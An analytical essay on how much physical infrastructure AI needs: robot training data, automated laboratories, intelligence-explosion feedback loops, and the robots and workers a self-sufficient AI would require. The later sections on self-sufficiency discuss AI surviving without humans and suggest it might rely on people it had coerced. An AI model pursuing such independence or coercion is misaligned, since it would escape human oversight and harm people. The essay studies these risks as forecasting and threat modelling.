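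This seems to conflict with EgoScale, whose model benefited from human video before it was trained on any robot data. The difference may be due to the amount of video. Three hours can help a model apply skills it already has in a new kitchen or under a new rule, while 20,000 hours can teach the skills themselves, which a little robot data can then adapt to a particular machine.

### World models

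A robot could also learn how the world responds to actions before it learns to act. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025, applies LeCun's idea of predicting abstract summaries of a scene. Meta first trained it on more than a million hours of internet video, with no data on motor commands. Meta then used about 62 hours of recordings from a robot arm to teach the model how each command changes the scene. One robot could record that much in under three days.

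A person gives the robot a photograph of the result they want. V-JEPA 2 predicts the result of each of many possible movements, the robot makes the movement whose predicted result is closest to the photograph, and the process repeats. Meta tested this on robot arms in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. The arms picked up an object and put it in the right place in 65 to 80 percent of attempts, depending on the object. This success resembles the passive kittens' quick recovery after hours of watching.

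But picking up a cup is much easier than using a syringe. The model also took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, and the researchers had to search for a camera position that worked. The experiment shows that 62 hours of robot data can be enough for a model trained on video to control an arm in simple tasks, but it doesn't show how much data a harder skill would take.

World models can also help a robot that has plenty of other data. In π0.7, a separate model trained largely on internet images and video generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the gripper already on the fridge handle. The robot's control model then produces the movements to reach that state. The generated images give the robot access to knowledge from the internet that its own recordings lack, but this doesn't show that π0.7 could have worked with fewer robots.

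### AI agents that run the training

Training robots takes a lot of human labour. After each attempt, someone has to judge whether it worked, change the program if it didn't, and put the objects back. Xiao and colleagues at NVIDIA and two universities gave most of this work to AI coding agents, each controlling its own pair of robot arms.

People first record a few minutes of successes and failures, which an agent uses to write software that scores each attempt. When the task is to push pins into 4-millimetre holes, the software checks whether the pin lines up with the hole, how far down the gripper is, and how much force is on it. The agent also writes a routine for resetting the scene, and people check its work. After that, the agent works on its own. It reads research papers, edits the training code, runs the robot, studies recordings of failed attempts and tries again.

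The agents reached 99 percent success on tasks such as inserting a pin and cutting a zip tie, where success meant completing the task within eight tries.

The team then compared one, four and eight robots. The agents worked on different ideas in parallel and copied whatever worked for the others.

| Task | Time with one robot | Time with eight robots | Total robot time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | about 5 hours | about 2 hours | from 5 to 16 robot-hours |
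| Pin insertion | over 1.5 hours | about 40 minutes | from over 1.5 to about 5 robot-hours |

Eight robots learned each skill only about two and a half times as fast as one robot, so they used roughly three times as much robot time in total. Robots in the larger group were idle for more of the time because the agents spent longer reading about one another's work. The cost of running the agents also rose faster than the number of robots. It would therefore make more sense to have most of the robots in a large fleet learn different skills.

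ENPIRE mainly reduces the need for people, which matters because operators would be the larger expense in a fleet of 100,000. It also suggests that lessons from one task can help with another. After the pin task, the agents wrote notes on what had worked, and those notes helped new agents learn to seat a graphics card in a computer.

### Bulk experience, final adjustment or touch?

Robots still need a lot of physical experience, but people can supply most of it. Without early training, Generalist's robots succeeded 19 percent of the time on average, and an hour of robot data was far from enough. After training on hundreds of thousands of hours of recorded human activity, they could learn a skill reliably from about an hour of robot data. EgoScale and V-JEPA 2 follow the same pattern, with 4 and 62 hours of general robot data respectively.

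If that pattern holds, training would require few robots. Suppose an AI has to learn 10,000 skills, and each takes a robot between 1 and 16 hours. A hundred robots working day and night could finish in between four days and ten weeks. If harder skills took a hundred times as long, 10,000 robots could learn them in the same time, and manufacturers made more humanoids than that in 2025. This calculation is weak because the measured skills are short, and nobody has shown that a long job like rebuilding an engine is just a series of tasks like packing a phone.

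Physical Intelligence's results are a reason for caution, because its model didn't benefit from human video until it had learned from many different robots, and π0.7 improved when it had more recordings of robots at work. The company may need all this robot data because ordinary video doesn't show movements that a robot could make. Some of Generalist's recordings do, because the people in them hold a pair of robot-like grippers. Generalist also says that people using its devices work faster than teleoperators.

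Touch and force are the most likely reasons for robots to need more experience of their own. Kareer and colleagues couldn't tell from video how far a hand had opened around an object, so they used only robot data to teach their model when to open and close its gripper. The ENPIRE agents had no touch sensors, but they could read the twisting force in the gripper's motor, and Xiao and colleagues found this crucial for noticing when an object slipped and controlling the grip. Both results fit Brooks's argument that video omits what a hand feels, although the ENPIRE result also shows that a motor reading can supply some of that information.

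A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same hours of human activity, one with force readings and one without, and compare how much robot practice each needed to learn delicate work. Nobody appears to have published such a test at the scale of Generalist's dataset. If the copy trained with force readings needed much less practice, companies could collect the missing data with sensor gloves instead of robots.

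## Does progress in science and AI wait for physical experiments?

Even an AI that never handled objects would depend on the physical world. It couldn't know that a new drug works until somebody tested it, and it would need chips and electricity to run. This claim is weaker than Brooks's, because people or simple machines could do the testing and building. The dependence could still slow AI down a great deal if important kinds of progress have to wait for physical work.

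### Three ways AI could improve AI

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, describe three feedback loops through which AI could speed up its own development. In the software loop, AI systems take over the work of an AI company's researchers and find better training methods, which produce models that are better at finding further improvements. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC (which makes chips) and ASML (which builds the machines that print them). In the chip production loop, robots mine the raw materials, build chip factories and run them.

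| Loop | Physical work it needs | Main delay | Possible gain in effective compute | Chance that progress keeps accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | running existing computers | about 3 months to train a leading model | 10¹² times | about 50% |
| Chip technology | hardware experiments, refitting factories | months to refit, many more to print the chips | 10⁶ times | about 65% |
| Chip production | mining, construction, factory work | years to build a factory | 10⁵ times | about 80% |

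Effective compute counts an algorithm that halves the computing a task needs as equal to doubling the number of chips. In recent years, each thousandfold increase in effective compute has brought an improvement about as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Better software could add four more such improvements, and better chip technology another two. Producing more chips could add about two using energy captured on Earth, or five if machines in space captured all of the sun's output.

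Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. For software, they assume that training the first AI to match top human experts will take 10²⁹ operations, while a person learns with about 10²⁴, so closing that gap would be a 100,000-fold gain. The remaining ten-million-fold gain is their guess at how far software could surpass the brain. The chip technology figure has a firmer basis because physics limits how little energy an ordinary computing step can use, but only a hundredfold gain looks possible with the current kind of chip.

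Only the chip production loop needs a robot workforce. The software loop needs an enormous number of computers, but AI companies already have those and the people to keep them running. Davidson and colleagues classify chip technology as virtual because AI would do only the thinking, though they acknowledge that hardware experiments are physical. Human technicians already do those experiments and could continue. If the estimates are right, AI could therefore improve a great deal before anyone built large numbers of robots.

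A large possible gain doesn't mean that the software loop will get there. Suppose AI does all the research, and the amount it can do rises in proportion to the efficiency of its software. If each doubling of total research effort doubles that efficiency *r* times, then each doubling of efficiency takes this many times as long as the one before:

2^(1/r − 1)

Davidson and colleagues use an estimate of 1.2 for *r*, so each doubling would take 11 percent less time than the last. After ten doublings, or one GPT-sized jump, the next doubling would take less than a third as long as the first. But the estimate ranges from 0.4 to 3.6. At 0.4, each doubling would take almost three times as long as the last, and the loop would soon fizzle out. This wide range explains the roughly even odds in the table, which come from a companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*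 (2025). The odds leave out regulation and conflict.

Davidson's own forecast is well below a trillionfold gain. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, he thought the software loop would most likely fit three years of AI progress into one, and possibly as many as ten years' worth. Effective compute was growing about tenfold a year at the time, so three years of progress would be one GPT-sized jump. After that, AI might have to wait for more and better chips.

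Some software research also depends on physical work, such as collecting new data from experiments. Davidson and colleagues doubt that such work would hold back the rest, because they think it contributes little to progress and that faster AI progress would bring inventions that shorten the slow steps. The second reason is less certain, because an AI can quickly shorten a delay that is mostly planning, but not one that is mostly waiting for something to heat, grow or set.

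### What calculation can settle

OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) points out that ideas in mathematics and physics can often be checked without physical experiments, while progress in biology depends on laboratory work. Physics only partly fits this description, because a theory can be consistent and still be false. Scientists can do without measurements if they know the rules that govern a system and can feasibly calculate what follows from them. Otherwise they need measurements, although somebody may already have made them.

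Materials science is in between. The laws that govern atoms are well known, but exact calculations usually take too much computing power, so researchers use approximations. AI has used these approximations to identify millions of materials that should be stable. Only several hundred of them had been made when *From prediction to realization* was published. Most of the others may be unmade simply because no one has tried, but work at an automated laboratory in Berkeley, California, has shown that calculation also leaves other questions unanswered.

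The A-Lab is a robotic laboratory that makes inorganic powders. One robot arm works at a station that weighs and mixes the ingredients, another loads them into four furnaces, and a third takes the cooled samples to an instrument that identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. If half or less of a sample is the intended material, the software proposes a different recipe. People choose the targets, refill the powders, clean sample holders and deal with faults. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that the A-Lab tried 353 recipes in 17 days and made 36 of its 57 target materials.

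Calculations had predicted that 50 of the 57 materials would be stable and the rest very nearly so, but a material's predicted stability had no clear relation to whether the A-Lab could make it. Some predictions were probably wrong. For example, the standard method predicts that one compound of lanthanum, manganese and oxygen is highly unstable, although chemists have often made it.

Data from past experiments helped more. Software trained on tens of thousands of published recipes supplied the successful recipe for 30 of the 36 materials. But only 30 percent of all the recipes the A-Lab tried worked, and it had to try them to find out which.

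### Who checks the results?

Szymanski and colleagues reported 41 new materials from 58 targets. Leeman, Liu and colleagues reviewed these results in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024) and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated reading of X-ray patterns unreliable. They also pointed out that the predictions gave each element its own fixed positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals different elements often share positions at random. About two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted materials.

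In an *Author Correction* (2026), the A-Lab team replied that "new" had meant new to the software, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and four that they couldn't confirm by X-ray, which left 36. This total counts partly disordered versions as successes, so it measures whether the robots made roughly the intended compounds, not whether they discovered anything. The team also had to recheck the X-ray patterns by hand.

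The laboratory has since become faster. It works at about 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026). When a rack jams at night, a graduate student gets an alert, looks through the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the problem remotely.

A Google system described in October had a similar problem but caught the mistake itself. Its AI agent designed molecules, tested them with a liquid-handling robot and used the results to plan the next round. In one test, it seemed to have found a better molecule for detecting the protein myoglobin. Control experiments then showed that the molecule wasn't recognising myoglobin, so the agent changed its design rules and did better in the next round, according to 科学网's *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (2026). People still approve the designs and supervise the robot.

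### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks published a larger experiment in February 2026. They connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory in Boston and asked the model to reduce the cost of making proteins without living cells. This method mixes DNA with the contents of broken-open bacteria and other ingredients. The laboratory consists of carts, each with one instrument and a robot arm, and a track that carries samples between them. GPT-5 chose the mixtures, the carts prepared them in plastic plates with 384 small wells, and software sent the measurements back to GPT-5 for the next round.

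The laboratory tested about 36,000 mixtures in six rounds over six months. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report that the best mixture produced a standard test protein for $422 a gram, 40 percent less than the previous record of $698.

People did more than this summary suggests. Ginkgo's staff wrote the programs that ran the instruments. Eight staff members prepared and loaded supplies and did manual experiments, and another six monitored the laboratory remotely. Between the third and fourth rounds, the staff also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract, which made up over 90 percent of the previous record-holder's cost. GPT-5 got internet access and a copy of the paper describing that record at about the same time. Performance then jumped, but nobody can say how much of that came from GPT-5's reasoning. The $422 figure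 also comes from small tubes that people filled by hand, which were used because the reaction works better in them than on the plates.

The recipe also may not work well for other proteins. When Smith and colleagues used one of their best mixtures to make 12 others, only six appeared in large enough amounts to see with a standard laboratory test.

Other automated laboratories handle more varied work. In November, *Nature* published a description of AutoDNA, a Shanghai Jiao Tong University system that coordinated more than 20 kinds of instrument through over 11,000 steps of biological experiments, according to 新浪网's *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (2026). At Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, researchers gave a robot scientist called Eve information on the genes and metabolism of baker's yeast. Eve identified open questions in existing biological knowledge and proposed experiments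 to answer them, according to the university's *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026).

### Can better reasoning replace experiments?

A better planner can avoid some experiments. Powders in a furnace usually react two at a time, and the A-Lab logs each reaction. If a new recipe starts by producing the same intermediate materials as an earlier failure, the software can predict the result and skips the rest. This cut the number of recipes worth trying by up to 80 percent for some targets. GPT-5 also suggested several cheap ingredients that had been important to the previous record before it had seen the paper about them.

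But another result from the Ginkgo experiment suggests that reasoning had limits. In the first three rounds, a second language model, acting as a senior scientist, scored GPT-5's designs before the laboratory ran them. The best mixtures came from designs with both low and high scores. If the scores had been a good guide, the laboratory could have skipped most of the plates. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may judge better, but they would need to improve a lot before their judgement could replace the tests.

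Testing every mixture is impractical because 20 ingredients at five possible concentrations each make about 95 trillion mixtures, more than two billion times as many as Ginkgo tested. The planner therefore has to learn from one round before choosing the next, and each round takes time.

Ginkgo's mixtures usually sat in an incubator for 20 hours. If all the plates in a round had incubated together, six rounds would have taken five days, under 3 percent of the six months the project lasted. Most of the time therefore went on other things, and better planning, more machines or faster deliveries could have shortened much of it. The incubation time also varied, since some plates spent only six hours in a shaking incubator.

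The A-Lab shows that hurrying experiments can make them fail. Its furnaces held each batch at full temperature for four hours, which is short for this kind of chemistry, and slow reactions caused 11 of the 17 clear failures. When the researchers ground up some failed samples and reheated them at higher temperatures, they obtained two more of the target materials. An AI that understood the chemistry perfectly might have found faster recipes, but it might still have had to wait longer for some of the materials.

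Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the effect of a fixed delay. If a fraction *f* of a project's time can't be shortened and everything else becomes *s* times faster, the whole project speeds up by

1 ÷ (f + (1 − f)/s)

The result can't exceed 1 ÷ *f*, however large *s* is. At Ginkgo, that limit would be about 36, because six months could shrink to five days. If a drug takes ten years to develop, and researchers spend five of those years watching what happens to patients, infinitely fast thinking would only halve the total.

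*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in just a few years. Doing it in five years, for example, would require research to go 20 times as fast, so unavoidable waiting could take up no more than 5 percent of the original time. Ginkgo's experiment meets that condition, but the imaginary drug doesn't.

However, many long experiments can run at the same time. If AI systems started a thousand five-year drug trials in the same year, all the results would be in five years later. Long experiments are a severe obstacle only when each one depends on the result of the last. A century of medicine may contain many such sequences, since researchers often choose a treatment because of how patients responded to an earlier one. An AI could shorten some of them by finding an early sign, such as a change in the blood, that reliably predicts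 the later outcome. But someone would first have to wait for the later outcomes to check that the sign predicted them.

### How many machines would research need?

Automating research takes far less hardware than replacing manual workers. Ten thousand copies of the 2023 A-Lab would need 30,000 robot arms, about 5 percent of 2025 production. Together, these labs could test over 200,000 recipes a day. Newer laboratories should do more with each machine. Google DeepMind (2025) announced plans for a British laboratory that would make and test hundreds of materials a day, compared with the A-Lab's 21 recipes.

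People would still have to load supplies and make repairs. If each of 10,000 laboratories needed 14 general-purpose robots to replace the people who did this work at Ginkgo, that would add 140,000 robots. Binder's model of an automated American economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years, over a hundred times as many as the laboratories' arms and general-purpose robots combined.

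This estimate covers small-scale chemistry and biology. It leaves out telescopes and particle accelerators, which take years to build, and the factories that make laboratory instruments and chemicals. Clinical trials depend more on willing patients than on robots. The chip production loop is much more demanding, because a robot workforce that builds and runs chip factories also has to get materials from mines and electricity from power stations.

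## How many machines would a self-sustaining AI need?

An AI that had to survive without people would need that whole chain of mines, power stations and chip factories, and enough machines to do the manual work in all of them. The number of machines depends on how much industry the AI uses, how much of the work is still manual, and how fast robots can do it. Nobody seems to have measured the first two, so published estimates are mostly guesses and differ enormously.

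### What self-sufficiency requires

In *Self-sufficient AI*, Cotra (2026) counts AI systems as self-sufficient only if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human had died. Today's systems would fail this test because, as AI Impacts points out, people run the power stations that supply their electricity.

A self-sustaining AI would first need robots to repair its power supply and data centres, and eventually to replace its chips. It could begin to grow without new hardware by shrinking its models and running more copies on the same chips. To grow further, it would have to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and put up new buildings and power stations. Over longer periods it would also need substitutes for materials that ran out, and protection against dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

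The test depends on both what the AI can do and how widely people have installed AI and robots. An AI might know how to run a power station and still fail the test because nobody had installed robots in one. Cotra sees this as a strength of the definition, because she expects companies to automate the whole supply chain soon after AI becomes able to run it. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay this by more than a couple of years. If she is wrong, AI could be clever enough for self-sufficiency long before it had the machines, which is roughly what Lee expects.

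In a later post in Planned Obsolescence, Cotra divides the path into three levels, based on what would happen to a sector if its people or its AI disappeared.

| Level | Test |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Without people, output falls but doesn't stop |
| Parity | Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Output rises when the people leave |

Farming hasn't reached adequacy, because tractors and harvesters would stand idle if nobody operated them. Chess has reached supremacy, since a human partner no longer helps a chess program. Cotra applies the three levels to AI research and to AI production, which includes chips, chip factories and power plants, for a total of six milestones. She expects AI research to reach its three milestones first. The resulting AI would learn physical skills from much less data, and the remaining work would mainly be installing it in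 enough places and building enough actuators.

Adequacy in production comes closest to self-sufficiency, but it is weaker because it requires only that robots working alone produce something. Suppose a tenth of all chips and factory equipment wears out each year, and robots can replace only half of that. Production would be adequate, but the AI population would still shrink towards nothing.

Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work and nobody knows how replaceable the remaining workers are. The number of people still needed would then matter a great deal, because an AI that depended on a million workers would need the cooperation of a large part of society. If it needed only hundreds or thousands, it might manage with people who wanted to help it or whom it had coerced.

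### Hiring hands instead of building them

AI could direct human workers before there were enough robots. Forethought describes manual workers who wear phones with cameras and microphones while an AI watches and advises them. The AI would also redesign how factories work and coordinate large projects in real time. Cotra imagines a more extreme version, in which unskilled people with cameras and earpieces do what the AI tells them. Lee agrees that AI could run a whole society this way a decade or more before robots could replace everyone, though he hopes people wouldn't put up with it.

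Forethought estimates that AI direction could raise physical output about tenfold, by multiplying three gains.

| Source of the gain | Increase | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 times | the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 times | top firms are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 times | office workers change jobs once AI does their old ones |

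The product is 12, which Forethought rounds to 10. Only the first two gains reduce the number of people needed for a given output. Together they would let 2 million people do work that now takes 12 million. That is probably too optimistic. Top firms may be productive partly because they employ better workers, in which case the calculation counts part of that advantage twice. These firms may also own better machines, which workers elsewhere wouldn't get from advice through an earpiece.

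AI agents already hire people on a small scale. In February 2026 Alexander Liteplo and Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents post tasks, choose workers and pay them. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) notes that no contract or labour law was written for this arrangement, since no legal system recognises the agent as a person. According to Semafor, the site had more than 11,000 job ads, including one for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour. One agent helping to run a convention found that the beer was running low and paid a person to deliver more.

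Workers were much easier to find than jobs. More than 518,000 people, about 47 for every ad, had signed up by mid-February, according to a WIRED figure cited in Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human*. The sign-up figures may be unreliable, though. Landes reports in *Rent-a-Human* that when the site claimed over 70,000 members, researchers could find only 83 visible profiles. Landes also describes a $40 post office pickup that drew 30 applicants but was never completed. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

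RentAHuman has since moved on to longer experiments, such as a laundromat with an AI manager, according to its profile on the website of its backer, Y Combinator. The laundromat is the more useful test because the agent has to manage staff and money and recover when something goes wrong. Even so, running a laundromat is very different from running a power station, whose owners wouldn't let in an unknown worker taking instructions through an earpiece.

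### Thousands of people or tens of millions?

In her debate with Lee, Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population of reasonable size would need millions of bodies, though perhaps only thousands would have to be human if robots did nearly everything else.

Lee thinks thousands is far too few. Someone has to climb telephone poles, cut timber and crawl through tight spaces to connect cables. These jobs are so scattered that a small group living in one place couldn't do them all, even if robots did 99 percent of each. Cotra and Lee are both guessing, and Lee says he doesn't know whether the answer is in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

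To go from 10 million people to 5,000, robots would have to do 99.95 percent of the work. Even a government-backed Japanese study in the 1970s proposed a smaller cut for a single metalworking factory. According to Freitas and Zachary (1981), 10 people would run it around the clock instead of about 750, a cut of 98.7 percent. If every industry behind AI achieved the same, 10 million workers would become about 133,000, many more than Cotra's thousands and far fewer than Lee's millions. But the factory's staffing figure was a forecast, and a factory is easier to automate than a mine or a telephone network.

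Lee's argument also implies that the number of sites could matter more than the amount of work. If an AI relied on 50,000 sites and each needed one person on duty at all times, it would need about 210,000 people working 40-hour weeks, even if they spent most of their time waiting. Travelling repair crews could reduce that number at sites where repairs could wait a day or two.

Estimates for civilisation as a whole are much higher. The science fiction writer Charles Stross suggested that maintaining today's technology takes between 100 million and a billion people, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). Crooked Timber's *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation* estimates about 600 million, based on an American population of 400 million, 100 million people abroad who make goods for them, and another 100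 million who supply those workers.

These totals are too high for an AI, because they include children, pensioners, and everyone who feeds, teaches and treats other people. Some of Stross's reasoning also applies only to humans. In a longer extract in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, he points out that a speciality with only 500 experts still has to train about 20 new ones a year, as well as their future teachers. An AI could copy a trained model instead.

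His point about specialities still matters, because industry needs someone who can fix each type of machine, however rarely it breaks. Halving the size of an AI population therefore might not halve the workforce that supports it. Robots would have an advantage here if they were good enough, because one robot could load the skills of a hundred specialists.

American employment figures give a rough guide to the industries that matter. In 2024, US employers had about 13 million people in manufacturing, 8 million in construction, over 6 million in transport and warehousing, and about 600,000 each in utilities and in mining and logging, for a total of about 28 million. An AI would need most of the utilities and much of the mining, but not the factories that make food, clothes and furniture, the builders who work on houses, or the lorry drivers who supply supermarkets. Many of the 28 million work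 at desks, and software could replace them without a robot.

On the other hand, the United States imports most of its advanced chips and many of its materials, so the figures leave out essential workers in Taiwan and elsewhere. Ten million manual workers is therefore a plausible round number, but it could easily be several times too high or too low. Cotra would like someone to map the whole supply chain and record what people and robots do at each step, which would replace this guess with a count.

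### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Even with enough bodies, an AI might not know how to use them. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the chip factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan have tacit knowledge, which is learned through practice and hard to write down, such as which settings prevent a particular fault in a particular machine.

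Cotra answers that companies will already have trained AI systems to do this work, because chips are in short supply and automating the factories would be profitable. She also argues that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

The first answer is a good reply to Lee's thought experiment, because Cotra expects AI to learn the work while the experts are still there. It is less convincing where there are few examples to learn from or little money to be made. Lee suspects that routine work in chip factories is already automated and that people mostly handle repairs, so an AI might see few examples of each fault. Collier, the debate's moderator, added that suppliers of obscure components have less reason to train an AI on what they do. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to cover those jobs.

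Her second answer leaves open how long the learning would take. An AI may think quickly, but the speed of the machines determines how long a test run in a chip factory takes. Meanwhile, the AI's existing chips would be wearing out.

### Machines that build themselves

Engineers use the word closure for the share of a self-reproducing system's parts and materials that the system can make itself. A system with 95 percent closure still depends on outside suppliers for the other 5 percent.

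John von Neumann, whose growth model Binder uses, also asked whether a machine could build a copy of itself. He imagined one in a "sea" of spare parts, with a tape of instructions that told it which part to find next. The machine would pick up a part, check it, and attach it if it was right or throw it back if not. When the copy was complete, the machine would copy its tape into the new machine and switch it on.

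NASA's *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982) points out that the difficulty of self-reproduction depends on which parts a machine is given. If the parts are complicated enough, reproduction becomes trivial. For example, a robot could "reproduce" by inserting a fuse into another robot that was otherwise finished. It is much harder to make the components and the machines that produce them, because those machines contain components of their own.

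Suppose a factory contains *n* kinds of part, and that making each kind requires machines with an average of *k* further kinds. The complete list is then

n × (1 + k + k² + …) = n ÷ (1 − k)

as long as *k* is less than 1. If *k* is 0.5, the list is twice as long as the original, and if *k* is 0.9, it is ten times as long. If *k* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The NASA team pointed out that the world's industry already makes all its own machines, so a complete set must exist. They didn't know how small such a set could be, and that is the number a self-sufficient AI would most need to know.

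The team spent the summer of 1980 designing a self-reproducing factory for the Moon. Rockets would deliver a 100-ton "seed" containing mining robots, chemical plants, machines for casting and cutting parts, and robots to assemble them. Other robots would melt the soil into paving slabs, and a roof of solar cells would supply power. After a year of setup, the seed would make 100 tons of its own components every year, enough for a complete copy.

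Freitas and Zachary, who reported on the work, explain that the mass of 100 tons was about what four Apollo missions could have landed, and that some of the chemical equipment couldn't be much smaller. They chose the copying time of one year as a trial value. Neither figure came from a detailed design. They estimated the power needed at 0.47 to 11.5 megawatts. With one doubling a year after the set-up year, there would be 512 seeds after ten years, making about 51,000 tons a year. Freitas and Zachary projected a million tons by assuming that all existing machines would work together on each new one, so that it could start helping sooner.

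The study's closure figures cover only raw materials, and a factory with plenty of silicon could still be unable to make a chip. The team calculated that a design using 18 chemical elements could get all its materials by processing 45 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product, while one using the 84 elements in American industry would need almost 3,000. Both could reach 90 percent closure with 14 kilograms or less, so the team suggested that it might be cheaper to import the last 5 to 10 percent from Earth as "vitamin parts".

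The project would have started with a computer and robot arms that assembled another computer and set of arms from ready-made modules, and later from smaller and smaller parts. NASA never funded it, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004).

In a later plan by NASA researchers, chips were also the last thing to be made locally. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) describes starting with about 8 tons of machines that can't copy themselves. These would build cruder machines from lunar materials, and later generations would improve until the sixth could make everything. The third generation would make 90 percent of its electronics, but the industry would import its chips until the fifth. If it never made its own chips, imports would grow exponentially along with the industry.

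The finished industry would have from 60 to 100,000 humanoid robots, depending on how fast it manufactured things. Sixty is hard to believe because the model accounts for mass, power and production time, but not for how many different jobs a worker has to do in mining, chemistry and chipmaking. Metzger and colleagues describe the whole assessment as very rough.

An AI on Earth would have a much easier start because it wouldn't have to launch anything and could take over existing factories. It could also rely on a stock of spare chips for a while, as the lunar factory would rely on its vitamin parts. That would give it time to automate the chip factories, but it would pass Cotra's test only if the automated factories were running before the stock ran out.

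### A worked count

If the work now takes a known number of people, the number of robots that could replace them is

robots = workers × (human hours ÷ robot hours) ÷ relative speed ÷ availability

Relative speed compares a working robot with a person, and availability is the share of its scheduled hours in which the robot can actually work. Suppose 10 million people work 40 hours a week, and robots run for 140 hours a week, or 20 hours a day. If the robots are a third as fast as people and available 90 percent of the time, the answer is

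10 million × (40 ÷ 140) ÷ (1/3) ÷ 0.9 ≈ 9.5 million

A robot working at a third of human speed would almost exactly make up for its slow pace by working longer hours, so the AI would need about one robot per human worker. That speed is at the fast end of the range Epoch AI found for early 2026, when robots typically took 3 to 10 times as long as people.

Availability is harder to estimate. Lee says a typical prototype runs for an hour or two before its battery dies and needs repairs after a few days. Overheating limits Unitree's G1 to between a third and 60 percent availability. The table shows how many robots, in millions, it would take to replace 10 million workers.

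| Speed compared with a person | Available 90% of the time | Available 60% | Available 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 3.2 million | 4.8 million | 8.6 million |
| One-third | 9.5 million | 14 million | 26 million |
| One-tenth | 32 million | 48 million | 86 million |

These numbers are proportional to the number of workers, so if the true figure is 30 million, each entry triples. For comparison, Binder's model of an automated American economy has more than 20 million robots after about four years.

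Robots also wear out. If each lasts three years, a fleet of 9.5 million would need 3.2 million replacements a year, about 200 times as many humanoids as the world made in 2025, and a fleet of 32 million would need almost 11 million. If robots lasted ten years, the smaller fleet would need fewer than a million a year. The original 10 million have to include the workers who make the replacements, or the AI would need still more robots. Lee argues that an AI could manage with humanoids that broke down every week if it needed only a thousand, but that repairing millions of them would require a whole industry.

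The formula assumes that work can be shared out evenly, but Lee's scattered jobs can't be. A remote pumping station with five hours of manual work a week would occupy a slow robot for only 15 hours, but it would still need its own robot if the next site was far away. Special-purpose machines would lower the count, since one automatic loader can replace a whole team. The AI could also redesign its factories to need less manual work.

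The same method gives a rough estimate of how many robots it would take to do all the world's manual work. If a billion people do such work, again a round number, replacing them would take about 950 million robots at a third of human speed, or 3.2 billion at a tenth. The lower figure is close to the top of Lee's range of 100 million to a billion. The bottom of his range would require much faster robots, or special-purpose machines to do much of the work.

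The table gives estimates for all five meanings of "need". The first three assume that people keep the power stations and chip factories running.

| What the AI has to do | Machines needed | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Get better at cognitive work | none beyond its computers | software can check or score enough of the work |
| Learn physical skills | about 100 to 10,000 robots | people supply most of the training data |
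| Run experiments | about 170,000 robots and robot arms | 10,000 small chemistry and biology laboratories |
| Sustain itself without people | about 10 million to 30 million robots | the work now takes 10 million people |
| Do all manual work | about 1 billion to 3 billion robots | the work now takes a billion people |

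## How fast could factories produce robots?

A self-sustaining AI that needed 10 million to 30 million robots would have to wait for factories to make them. In their report for Epoch AI, Denain and Rivière estimated how fast production could grow if robots suddenly became able to do most manual jobs and money was no obstacle. They assumed that ordinary engineers, managers and factory workers would run the expansion, and they mostly left out robots that help build other robots, so their estimates cover the first few years, before large numbers of capable robots could help.

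One way to estimate how fast factories could produce robots is to measure how much wars have sped up production. Another is to look at how long new factories take to build and which parts would run out first.

### What wartime production suggests

Denain and Rivière compared how fast yearly output of several products grew before and after a sudden rise in demand. In the table, a growth rate of 2 means output doubled every year, and the last column divides the later rate by the earlier one.

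| Product | Growth rate before | Growth rate after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| Drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

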